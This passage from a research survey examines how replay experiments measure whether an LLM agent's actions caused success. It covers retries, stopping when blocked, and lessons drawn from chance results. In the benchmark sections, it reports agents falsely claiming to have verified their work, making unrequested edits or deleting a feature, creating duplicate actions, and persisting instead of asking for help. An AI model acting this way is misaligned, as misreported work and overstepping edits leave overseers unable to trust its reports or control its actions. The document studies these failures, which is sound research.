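Their additional tests with five replacements per step offer some evidence on how much luck matters. Of 1,175 steps, 851 (72%) had at least two successful replacements. If every rerun had a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, only 26% of steps would reach two. For luck alone to explain the result, that chance would have to be about 43%. Without reruns of the unchanged steps, the actual chance is unknown.

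On average, each mathematics run in this test had six steps where at least two replacements succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with Bonagiri and colleagues' conclusion that most failures come down to one or a few steps. A replacement can also succeed by correcting an earlier mistake, in which case the step it replaced was not a mistake.

Two other features make the results harder to interpret. First, the prompt for the model that writes the replacements includes the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful replacements fell from 63% to 41% on the web-search tasks, changed little in mathematics, and rose in programming. Second, on three of the four benchmarks, they had a language model predict whether the changed run would succeed rather than carrying out the run.

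They also report that 68% to 84% of the steps they blamed were correctly identified. But they count a step as correctly identified if at least one replacement makes the run succeed, which is also how they chose the steps to blame. This measure therefore can't detect harmless steps that met that test by luck.

A repair that rescues a run is valuable whatever caused the failure, but it doesn't show what the original action changed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a fairer comparison to train agents. It replays selected decisions from a restored state, once with the original action and once with an alternative chosen using only the history up to that point, so knowledge of how the run ended can't influence the choice. The same agent finishes both branches.

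### Testing step scores against replay

Many training methods score each step of a run by asking a language model to judge it, or by using the probability that the agent's own model gives to the action. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) tested whether such scores match replay measurements. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and it performed tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

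Zhang's current version uses 160 continuations from each of 172 steps, 27,520 in total, to compare the original action with alternatives the agent might have chosen. The continuations form two independent banks, so the measurements can be checked against each other.

The banks agreed well on the size of the effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but poorly on their order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.330. This can happen if a few steps matter a lot and most hardly matter. If one step changes the success rate by 60 points and nine others change it by less than 2, the large effect will show up in both banks and dominate the Pearson correlation. The order of the other nine will be mostly noise, which lowers the Spearman correlation because it gives every rank equal weight.

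The data seem to fit this explanation. In an earlier, larger set of 1,768 steps, replay showed no difference between the original action and the alternatives for 69.5% of the steps. But with as few as three reruns of the original action per step, replay could miss even large effects. If all three reruns fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the steps. Its ranking of the steps within a run matched the replay ranking only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.114 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.168. When Zhang shuffled the same scores among the steps of each run, the interval was −0.049 to 0.117. The two intervals overlap, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Noise in the replay measurements also lowers the correlation. In an earlier version of the paper, the interval after correcting for this noise was −0.08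 to 0.53, so the judge could still be fairly good.

In the earlier version, selecting steps by the agent's own confidence was no better than chance at finding the steps that mattered. Scores based on the model's probabilities mostly reflected how likely the model was to produce the action, with a median correlation of 0.75.

Zhang also used the scores to choose which action in a run to change. Changing that action raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points compared with rerunning the original action at the same step. This shows that the alternative actions helped, but not that the scores are useful for choosing where to intervene, because changing actions at other steps might have helped as much.

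To test this, Zhang applied the same rule for changing actions at randomly chosen steps. Changing actions at the scored steps did better by 3.33 points, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the advantage was real. If Zhang had compared the changed runs only with the original ones, the effect of the new actions would have been attributed to the scores.

The paper's conclusions have become more cautious. The earlier version stressed that no score reliably beat a shuffled copy of itself, and presented this as a negative result about the scores. The current version describes the main comparisons as unresolved and compatible with meaningful gains, and cautions against treating the scores as unnecessary. It also limits its claims about replay to one model, one environment and selected points in past runs.

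### A standard for claims about causes

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed making executed comparisons the standard for papers that explain why agents fail, while also accepting methods that have passed tests against such comparisons. They also proposed that researchers measure and publish whether their restored runs behave like the originals.

They illustrate the need with records of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of all the benchmark's tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design and is little evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

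Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change an agent's history while keeping its environment the same. Researchers can correct past errors, attribute the same text to a different source, replace the history with neutral text of equal length, or insert an error. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning.

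These changes measure only the effect of what the agent reads. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its history doesn't bring back the file. Measuring the full effect requires restoring the run to a point before the deletion.

Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each one and compared its continuation with the original run, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The saved states looked identical, but the continuations differed in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

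The problem arose because the saved state left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed it. Five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem.

Restored runs must have the same random events as the original if we want to learn what would have happened in that particular run. Measuring influence only requires them to produce each outcome as often as the original situation would. In this test, the final result was the same in every case because the program kept retrying until it succeeded.

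For models that run on another company's servers, an exact match may be impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent the same requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched.

Some developers already use a cautious form of this approach. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents already in use. Where possible, it replays a failure, changing the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it leaves the failure labelled "multi-cause" or "unknown". This reduces the risk of training a model to work around a broken tool.

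### Scoring an agent's own estimates

Replay could also show whether an agent judges its influence correctly. An experimenter would pause a run after the agent has chosen an action but before it acts. A copy of the agent would then estimate the chance of success with that action and with a named comparison action, so that the question doesn't affect the original run. The experimenter would replay the run with each action and compare the measured difference in success with the estimated difference.

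Random variation in the replays must not count against the agent. With n continuations for each action, one can subtract the expected noise from the squared error:

score = (x − d)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (n − 1)

Here x is the agent's estimate, p₁ and p₀ are the measured success rates, and d is p₁ − p₀. If the true rates are 90% and 80% and n is 50, noise adds 0.005 on average, as much as a 7-point error in the estimate would. The correction removes this on average, so a perfect agent would score about zero over many decisions.

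Some errors will remain because replay preserves facts that the agent can't see. In the earlier example, a restart adds 17 points if the failure is severe and 3 if it is mild. An agent that can't tell which it is should answer 10. It would be 7 points off every time, yet its estimates would be calibrated. The experimenter should also group decisions by the agent's estimate and compare the average effect in each group with that estimate.

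The test also needs fewer continuations this way, because errors in individual measurements largely cancel out. For 200 decisions like these, ten continuations per action would measure the average influence to within about 2 points. That takes 4,000 continuations, far fewer than measuring each decision that precisely would require.

Three comparisons would show whether an agent's estimates contain information. The estimates should be more accurate than a constant guess equal to the average effect and than the same estimates shuffled among the decisions. If the agent has any special knowledge of itself, its estimates should also be more accurate than those of another model that reads the same history.

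The same set-up can test whether success inflates an agent's view of its influence. When a run is replayed from one restored state, the same action will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. After each ending, the experimenter can ask the agent how much its action changed the chance of success. The true answer is the same either way, though the agent may have good reason to change its estimate, since the ending can reveal something about the situation. But if its estimates are higher after successes across many states, and replays show no greater influence in those cases, the agent is crediting its actions for good luck.

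As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored agents' estimates of their own influence in this way. The closest study is by Du and colleagues, who tested whether models can tell which steps of a written solution to a math problem mattered. They continued each solution 50 times from every step and measured how often the continuations reached the original final answer. In one example, a step that corrected a sign error raised this rate from 52% to 94%, while an earlier step with similar wording did not change it.

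Four models then read the solutions and rated how much each step had changed this probability, on a scale from −1 to 1. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, had also written the solutions. Du and colleagues scored each model on how well its ratings identified the roughly 2% of steps that mattered. Even the best model scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task did better, especially on solutions with a wrong answer. They reached about half the limit on those, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct solutions, so it was harder to tell from the text what had made a solution succeed than what had made it fail. Part of the gap may be because the decisive step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer.

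A model may have useful information that its text doesn't show. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to identify important reasoning steps. The classifiers were at least 80% accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% by reading the text, and guessing would give 50%. The study defined a step as important if the model couldn't reach the correct answer without it, but such a step doesn't necessarily raise the probability of success. For example, a calculation that the model would always get right may be necessary, but it doesn't raise the chance of success above the model's usual rate.

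Other work trains agents to assess their own steps, but compares the assessments with the final result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state its confidence at each step, and reduced the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that agents rated their own actions too favourably unless training tied the ratings to how often they completed tasks. Both methods improve agents' forecasts of success, but not their estimates of how much their actions influenced the result.

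### Where replay is costly or impossible

*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimated that replaying every action in 30 runs of an agent that repairs computer networks would take 114,520 continuations and about 6,000 hours on a graphics processor. Continuations from early steps take the longest because more of the run remains. One hour was enough for 618 continuations from late steps but only about 18 from the first three steps.

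The same work found that replay can miss harmful actions. A separate measure of how far the network was from being repaired identified 19 actions that had set the repair back. Replay gave all 19 a score of zero because the outcome was already close to settled, so the agent's chances hardly changed after them. An action that makes a problem worse has no measurable influence on success if the agent was going to fail anyway, although it could matter a great deal to an engineer who takes over.

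Replay can also understate influence when an agent later makes up for the change. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that when researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often expresses the same idea a few sentences later. The sentence then seems unimportant, although the idea may be essential. The paper therefore counts only the continuations in which the idea never returns. For the restart agent, this would mean comparing runs in which it restarts now with runs in which it never restarts.

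Sometimes there is no realistic alternative to test. In Zhang's earlier data, even after up to 300 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B failed to produce four different usable alternatives at 13.1% of steps, and Llama 3.1 8B failed at 26.8%. An experimenter can still force a different action, but this measures its effect in a situation the agent would rarely create itself.

Many real actions, such as making a payment or deleting a backup, can't be undone to see what would have happened otherwise. The replay therefore has to run in a copy of the environment with simulated tools, and its results hold only as far as the copy behaves like the original.

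People are even harder to restore to an earlier state, because a customer can't simply forget a reply they have read. A simulated customer can be reset, but the experiment then measures the agent's influence on the simulation. When an action is safe to withhold, developers can instead randomise whether the agent takes it across many real conversations and measure its average influence.

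## Whether agents judge the effect of retries correctly

When an attempt fails, an agent often tries again, sometimes after changing something. How much another attempt can help depends on why the last one failed.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each try, whatever the task, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The next try still has a 30% chance of success no matter how many have failed.

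Now suppose the agent has a 60% chance per try on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half. Its first try still succeeds 30% of the time, but five tries solve only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 49% of tasks. Of 100 tasks, 58 remain unsolved after two tries, and 50 of those are impossible, so the third try succeeds only 8% of the time (8/58 × 60%).

| Tries that have failed | Chance for the next try if all tasks are alike | Chance if half the tasks are impossible |
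|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 30% | 4% |

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites results for two coding agents that started each try afresh. Both gained less from retrying than they would have if every try had the same, independent chance of success. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected under that assumption. OpenHands rose from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%.

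*RetryRoute* (2026) shows that if the tries on each task are independent, a retry is never more likely to succeed than the try before it, and is less likely to whenever tasks differ in difficulty. In its tests of image-editing models, retries succeeded 17% to 53% as often as first tries. After one model had failed, a second try with the same model passed 14% of the time, which was better than stopping, but a try with a different model passed 44% of the time.

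An agent that fails on its first try can't tell from that failure alone whether retrying will help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first try and 98% within 32 tries. On multiplications with seven or more digits, it solved none in 32 tries.

Passes on later tries are also more likely to be false. Suppose the program that checks the results wrongly passes 5% of failures. In the example with impossible tasks, about 10% of the passes on the first try are false, compared with 36% on the third, because most of the tasks still unsolved by the third try are impossible.

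### Crediting the edit between two tries

Suppose again that every try has a 30% chance of success, and that the agent makes a useless edit before each retry. Success then follows 30% of the useless edits. If the agent gets up to five tries per task, 53% of its tasks end in a success right after a useless edit. An agent that noted "this edit fixed it" each time would record a false lesson on more than half of its tasks.

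The mistake is to compare the edited retry with stopping instead of with retrying without the edit. Retrying raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points over stopping, with or without the edit. A single run doesn't show what would have happened without the edit, so the agent can easily credit the edit for the effect of retrying.

*VRL-Bench* (2026) compares agents that write down lessons from their failures with agents that retry with no memory of earlier tries. Each agent got six tries at computer tasks, and the lesson-writing agents used one of three methods. Across six combinations of model and environment, one method beat plain retrying in five, another in four and the third in two. In one shopping environment, even the best method scored 45%, against 50% for plain retrying. Some lessons probably helped, but a success on a later try is weak evidence that any particular lesson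 did.

### Random failures and lasting ones

An agent that could tell why a call had failed would repeat it after a random fault and try something else after a lasting one. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tools with scrambled names, so the models had to learn what each tool did by using it. In one condition, 15% of valid calls returned a timeout at random. Repeating one of these calls would work 85% of the time, and the failed call did not count against the agent's budget.

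| Model | Repeated the call at once | Repeated it eventually | Tasks solved out of 5, no random failures | Tasks solved out of 5, random failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 5.5% | 2.05 | 1.40 |
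| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Toh and colleagues conclude that models with low rates mistook random failures for a sign that they had misunderstood the tool. The results in the last two columns make this conclusion less certain. GPT-OSS 20B solved nothing even without random failures, so it may not have understood the tool in the first place. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely repeated a call and still solved nearly everything. An agent that is only exploring can reasonably move on to another tool, whatever it thinks a second call would do.

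A harder condition added time limits and reassigned a quarter of the tool names between tasks. Timeouts were still just noise, but a name that had worked before might now run a different tool. The rate of immediate retries fell for seven models and rose for seven. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly retried 83.5% of its timed-out calls immediately, but it also called tools by outdated names 5.3 times per task, up from 2.3 when the changing names were the only difficulty. Willingness to retry is therefore a poor sign that an agent can tell timeouts from failures caused by outdated names.

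Some agents retry by changing a detail that isn't causing the failure. Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a file search by its old name, which no longer searched for files, and got empty results. It tried one search pattern after another, reasoning that the file name might end in a number.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) measured how often seven models repeated a failed strategy, or a superficial variant of it, after their environment changed. The share of runs with such a repeat ranged from 9.8% for GPT-5.5 to 40.7% for Grok-4.20. After one repeat, Kimi-2.6 made another on the next step 6% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 50% of the time.

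### When the failed call may have worked

A timeout can also hide a success. Suppose an agent asks a service to publish a software release, the call times out, and a lookup shows no release. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that three situations fit this evidence. The number of releases the service ends up with depends on which one is true:

| What happened to the first call | No retry | Plain retry | Retry with the original key |
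|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still running and will finish | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It finished, but the lookup is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The key is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the three situations are equally likely, as the benchmark assumes for scoring, a plain retry raises the chance of at least one release from 67% to 100% but lowers the chance of exactly one release from 67% to 33%. The retry reports success in all three situations, although it was needed in only one.

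Liu and colleagues therefore score the decision separately from its result. In one study, the prompt explained these rules and gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and a second, invalid one. When the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", the model retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40, used the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. Those 11 retries would have produced exactly one release if the first call had failed permanently, so a test based only on results could have counted them as sound. The related models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

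In a second study, the prompts offered no key and didn't explain that lookups can be out of date. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 93% of its decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. The order of the options can't change the effect of a retry, so the models' choices did not depend only on an estimate of that effect.

A single decision may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves over a whole run. In another test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved and so made no risky retries. They contrast this with Limbo, a longer test in which the same model created duplicates in 65% of the runs where the first call finished late, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. None of the 432 repeated calls that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

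Another remedy is to check before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a program that sits between a Gemini Flash-Lite agent and simulated business tools. After an unclear error, the program checks whether the action has already taken effect and repeats it only if it has not. It also attaches keys to the calls. At the highest fault rate, the program raised success at activating a customer's account from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%.

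On a second task, recording an invoice, the agent without the program succeeded 96% of the time at that fault rate but made duplicate entries in 76% of runs, which the success rate did not reflect. Its prompt told it to retry without checking, so these figures don't show what the model would have done on its own.

A further test on the customer task separated checking from retrying:

| After an unclear error | Success | Runs with duplicates |
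|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, and retry if the action seems not to have worked | 72% | 28% |

The whole improvement comes from checking. Many of the calls that returned errors had actually worked, so an agent that credited its retries for the eventual success would often be wrong.

### When earlier failures stay in the context

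After a failed try, an agent usually keeps the record of it in its context, the text it reads before choosing its next action. Yang proposes a model of how this could make retries worse. A task has T steps, and all must succeed. Each step goes wrong with probability ε₀ on the first try and with a higher probability ε₁ on every later one. The chance of getting through a try is then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ at first and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ afterwards, and

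P(success within K tries) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

The second part is the chance that the first try fails and at least one retry works.

Yang's model relies on only two published figures, both for the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If every try had independently had the same 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang sets p₁ to 11.3%, the value at which the formula gives 81.2%, and reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001. But choosing one number to match one result guarantees a good fit, so the fit is no evidence that the context did any harm.

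Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain these figures. If Verdent has a 93.7% chance per try of solving each of 81.2% of the tasks and no chance of solving the rest, it solves 76.1% on the first try and 81.2% within three tries, even if its context does no harm. Yang attributes the shortfall of USEagent and OpenHands to such differences. His proof that clearing the context before a retry always helps assumes that earlier failures raise the error rate, which is the claim in question.

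*The Cost of Failure* (2026) notes that agents make more errors and succeed less often on harder tasks, so ordinary runs can't show whether the errors themselves affect success. It therefore adds failures to an agent's history, or removes them, without changing the state of the environment.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that planting past errors in the context made later ones more likely, except in Qwen3 models that could reason before answering.

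For an affected model, retrying in the same context and retrying in a new one have different chances of success, so an agent judging whether another try is worthwhile needs to specify which kind.

### When no try can succeed

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied agents that needed outside help. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 software bugs and alters the task or its environment in one of twelve ways. Six of these create obstacles that only someone else can remove, such as source files the agent can't edit or a permanently lost connection. Eight models worked on the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, for 19,371 runs in all.

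Fixed rules identify the step at which an agent has seen enough to know that it needs help. If source files are protected, the agent must have had an edit refused, and must also have either seen who owns the files or had a permission change refused. If a connection is lost, the agent must have seen three failed calls in a row, because a temporary fault in the same benchmark gives the same error twice before clearing, so two errors could mean either. The rules set a reasonable point for asking for help, though they don't prove that repair is impossible.

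In runs that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence 98.6% of the time, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of these runs used up the budget, and every one of those had already gathered enough evidence. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Further tool calls after enough evidence | Reached the limit, no help option | Reached the limit, help option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 0% | 0% |
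| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 87.1% | 13.8% |

The last column comes from runs in which agents had a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it. Among pairs in which both runs gathered enough evidence, this option cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents with the option gathered the evidence no sooner than agents without it, so the option changed what they did with the evidence.

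This makes it hard to attribute persistence to a false belief about retries. An agent may expect its next call to fail and make it anyway because it was told to finish the task. Even without the help option, agents could stop and report that they had not verified the repair, but the new instructions made clear that stopping was acceptable. Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents how likely another try was to work. Asking would help distinguish a wrong estimate from a reluctance to stop.

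The models also persisted in different ways. When the connection was permanently lost, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further calls. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 79% of Kimi's further calls and 6% of Haiku's. Haiku kept changing its request, although no request could get through.

Agents handled temporary faults much better, ending 92% to 94% of those runs appropriately when they had no option to ask for help. When they had the option, they occasionally gave up too soon. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary loss of connection, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the connection would have returned. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi.

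Agents that asked for help described the obstacle more fully than they described their own work. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 requests from the runs with lasting obstacles and was not told which model had written them. It rated the description of the obstacle as complete in 99.7% of requests, but in 35.7% it rated the account of what the agent had finished, what remained and whether it had tested its changes as only partial. These ratings measure how complete the requests were, not whether they were true.

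An agent can also influence the outcome by asking for help. In a separate experiment on five lasting obstacles, Chen and colleagues reminded Qwen3-Coder 30B of the evidence it had gathered and removed the obstacle whenever it asked for help. The share of runs in which it asked rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and final success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. No run succeeded before the obstacle was removed.

### When there was nothing to fix

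In another ImpasseBench condition, the code no longer contained the reported bug. The right response was to say so and leave the code alone. Agents did this in 10.7% of 812 runs, and in 11.5% when they had the help option. Qwen3-Coder 30B did so most often, at 30%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Yet in 66% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, the agent had run the relevant code successfully before changing anything.

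About a fifth of the runs reached the step limit. It is unknown how many of the others claimed to have fixed the bug, because agents are also scored as wrong if they leave the code alone without saying that the bug is absent. In this condition and all the benchmark's others except the temporary faults, agents stated 5,674 times that they had verified their work. Chen and colleagues' audit supported 37 of these statements, contradicted 17 and left the rest undecided, so the false share could be anywhere from 0.3% to over 99%.

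In a follow-up on 102 other tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B again received reports of bugs that were already gone. Its final code passed the tests in 86 cases, but it gave the right response in only 13. Unchanged code should have passed every time, so the agent at best had no effect on the outcome, despite its 84% success rate.

Newer models make unnecessary changes too. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three models by asking them to review and fix five code changes that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 16 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other five runs, Fable 5.1 deleted the feature. The word "fix" may have suggested that something was wrong. When a checking program reported nothing to act on, all three models left the code alone every time.

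*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias towards action in five models on 200 tasks that needed no change. Telling agents to reproduce the problem first reduced this bias, but agents then also left partly fixed bugs alone. The instruction seems to have made them more reluctant to act even when acting would have helped.

### Why success after recovery overstates its effect

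A recovery step is an action meant to fix a run after something has gone wrong. The number of runs that succeed after a recovery step includes those that would have succeeded without it. In one of Chen and colleagues' follow-ups, software that automatically repeated failed calls restored the agent's work in all 102 runs with a temporary loss of connection, but the agent had also recovered in all 102 without the software.

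The paired test by Xiao and colleagues, which split runs into branches with and without an extra look at the environment, makes the size of the error visible. In one set of 65 tasks, the agent had an outdated observation and the extra look came four actions later. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Succeeds without the extra look | Fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with it** | 40 | 10 (rescues) |
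| **Fails with it** | 1 (harm) | 14 |

The agent succeeded in 50 of 65 tasks (77%) after the extra look, but it would have succeeded in 41 without it, so the look raised the success rate by only 14 percentage points. The paired runs show that 10 of the 50 successes (20%) needed the look. Tian and Pearl's bounds, calculated from the two success rates alone, would have placed that share between 18% and 48%.

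An agent can also be wrong about why a rescue happened. In a variant where the software took the extra look but hid what it showed, eight of the ten rescues still occurred. An agent that attributed those eight successes to the new information it had received would have named a cause that wasn't necessary.

The measured effect also depends on which runs researchers include. Xiao and colleagues tested an extra look at a point where the agent's information was already correct. In a set of 93 tasks that the agent had originally completed, the extra look could only do harm, and it lowered success by 6.5 points. When they added the 13 tasks that had originally failed, the loss shrank to 3.8 points.

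*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Recovery may well have helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because easier tasks make both recovery and success more likely, and an error that the agent never overcomes can be the reason a run fails.

Xiao and colleagues used their paired runs to train a program that predicts the chance of success with and without an extra look. It takes the extra look only when the predicted benefit outweighs the risk. In 300 new runs, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. A simpler program that reacted to signs of a faulty observation, and stepped in about as often, rescued 6 and harmed none. The difference was too small to show that predicting the effect of a recovery step works better than detecting that something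 is wrong.

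## How chance results enter later decisions

An agent's judgment of one run often affects the next. Some agents write down lessons from their successes and failures and read them before similar tasks. Others edit their own instructions or code and keep the edits that seem to help. If a result was due to chance, the agent may keep a wrong lesson or an edit that didn't help, and this can affect many later decisions.

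### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in a 1988 paper. For example, someone who bets their savings on a coin toss and wins has made a bad decision, but a judge with outcome bias would rate it as a good one because of the win. In Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, this judge is counting luck as skill.

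A single result is useful evidence when an agent knows little else. If an agent tries an unfamiliar tool and it fails, the agent has good reason to doubt it. But suppose a tool has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the alternative in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the first tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the alternative's 60.4%. Unless something has changed, the agent should keep using the first tool.

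Agents that write lessons from their own runs can easily draw false lessons from chance results. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gives the example of ReasoningBank, a published method that uses different instructions for successful and failed runs. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and write strategies to prevent a repeat. If a good tool failed by chance, there was no mistake to correct, but the instructions still require a lesson.

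### Lessons from a chance failure

Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons change an agent's next decision. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task came with two interchangeable tools and a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, with a gap of at least 15 percentage points. No single further result could reverse their order. Each test had three steps:

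1. A scripted agent uses one of the two tools, which either succeeds or fails with a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the result, so it contains no information about the tool's quality. Every task had all four combinations of tool and result.
2. A model reads the record of this run and writes a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes.
3. A new session of the same model sees the log, the previous result and one note, and names the tool it would use first in the next run.

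The note was the lesson from the previous run, the lesson from the run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an order to use the worse tool. The sessions otherwise had the same information, so comparing the first three types of note isolates the effect of the lesson.

Before the main run, Nakayashiki fixed the tasks, the code and the analysis and deposited them publicly with a timestamp. This matters because a researcher who tries many analyses and reports the most striking one can mistake luck for an effect, just as an agent can. The 11 models gave 90,084 valid answers. On average, they chose the worse tool this often:

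| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, the lesson raised the rate from 0.4% to 11.6%, an increase of 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.7). Every session included the log, in which the better tool was still clearly better, and the lesson contained no new observation about either tool.

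The same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run was a success (0.2%). It changed decisions only alongside a report that the better tool had just failed. No session received a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice mattered or whether a second mention of the failure would have been enough.

### When switching tools is a mistake

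Switching tools after a failure is sometimes reasonable, because the fault may still be there. With the two tools from the earlier example, an agent should switch if it thinks the first tool is more than 28% likely to still be broken. At 28%, the first tool's overall chance of success is 60%, the same as the alternative's.

Nakayashiki addressed this by stating in the log, for half of the tasks, that failures were independent and that the next run had always started normally. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Most of the overall effect therefore comes from tasks where the switch was defensible, but the 4.2-point effect in the tasks with the added statement reflects clear errors.

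Even in the tasks without that sentence, the failure alone rarely led to a switch, since sessions with an irrelevant note had the same information and almost always stayed with the better tool. But the models had no information about where their notes came from except that they were from earlier runs of the task, so they may have treated a lesson as a summary of more than the single run behind it.

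Some of the lessons show how the error can arise. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other backup tool if the first one fails. This advice is sensible within a run, but in the next session the model applied it at the start of a new run, before anything had failed, and chose the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote that a tool with this record fails in about one run in eight, so one failure didn't show that the choice was wrong.

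### Differences between models and two remedies

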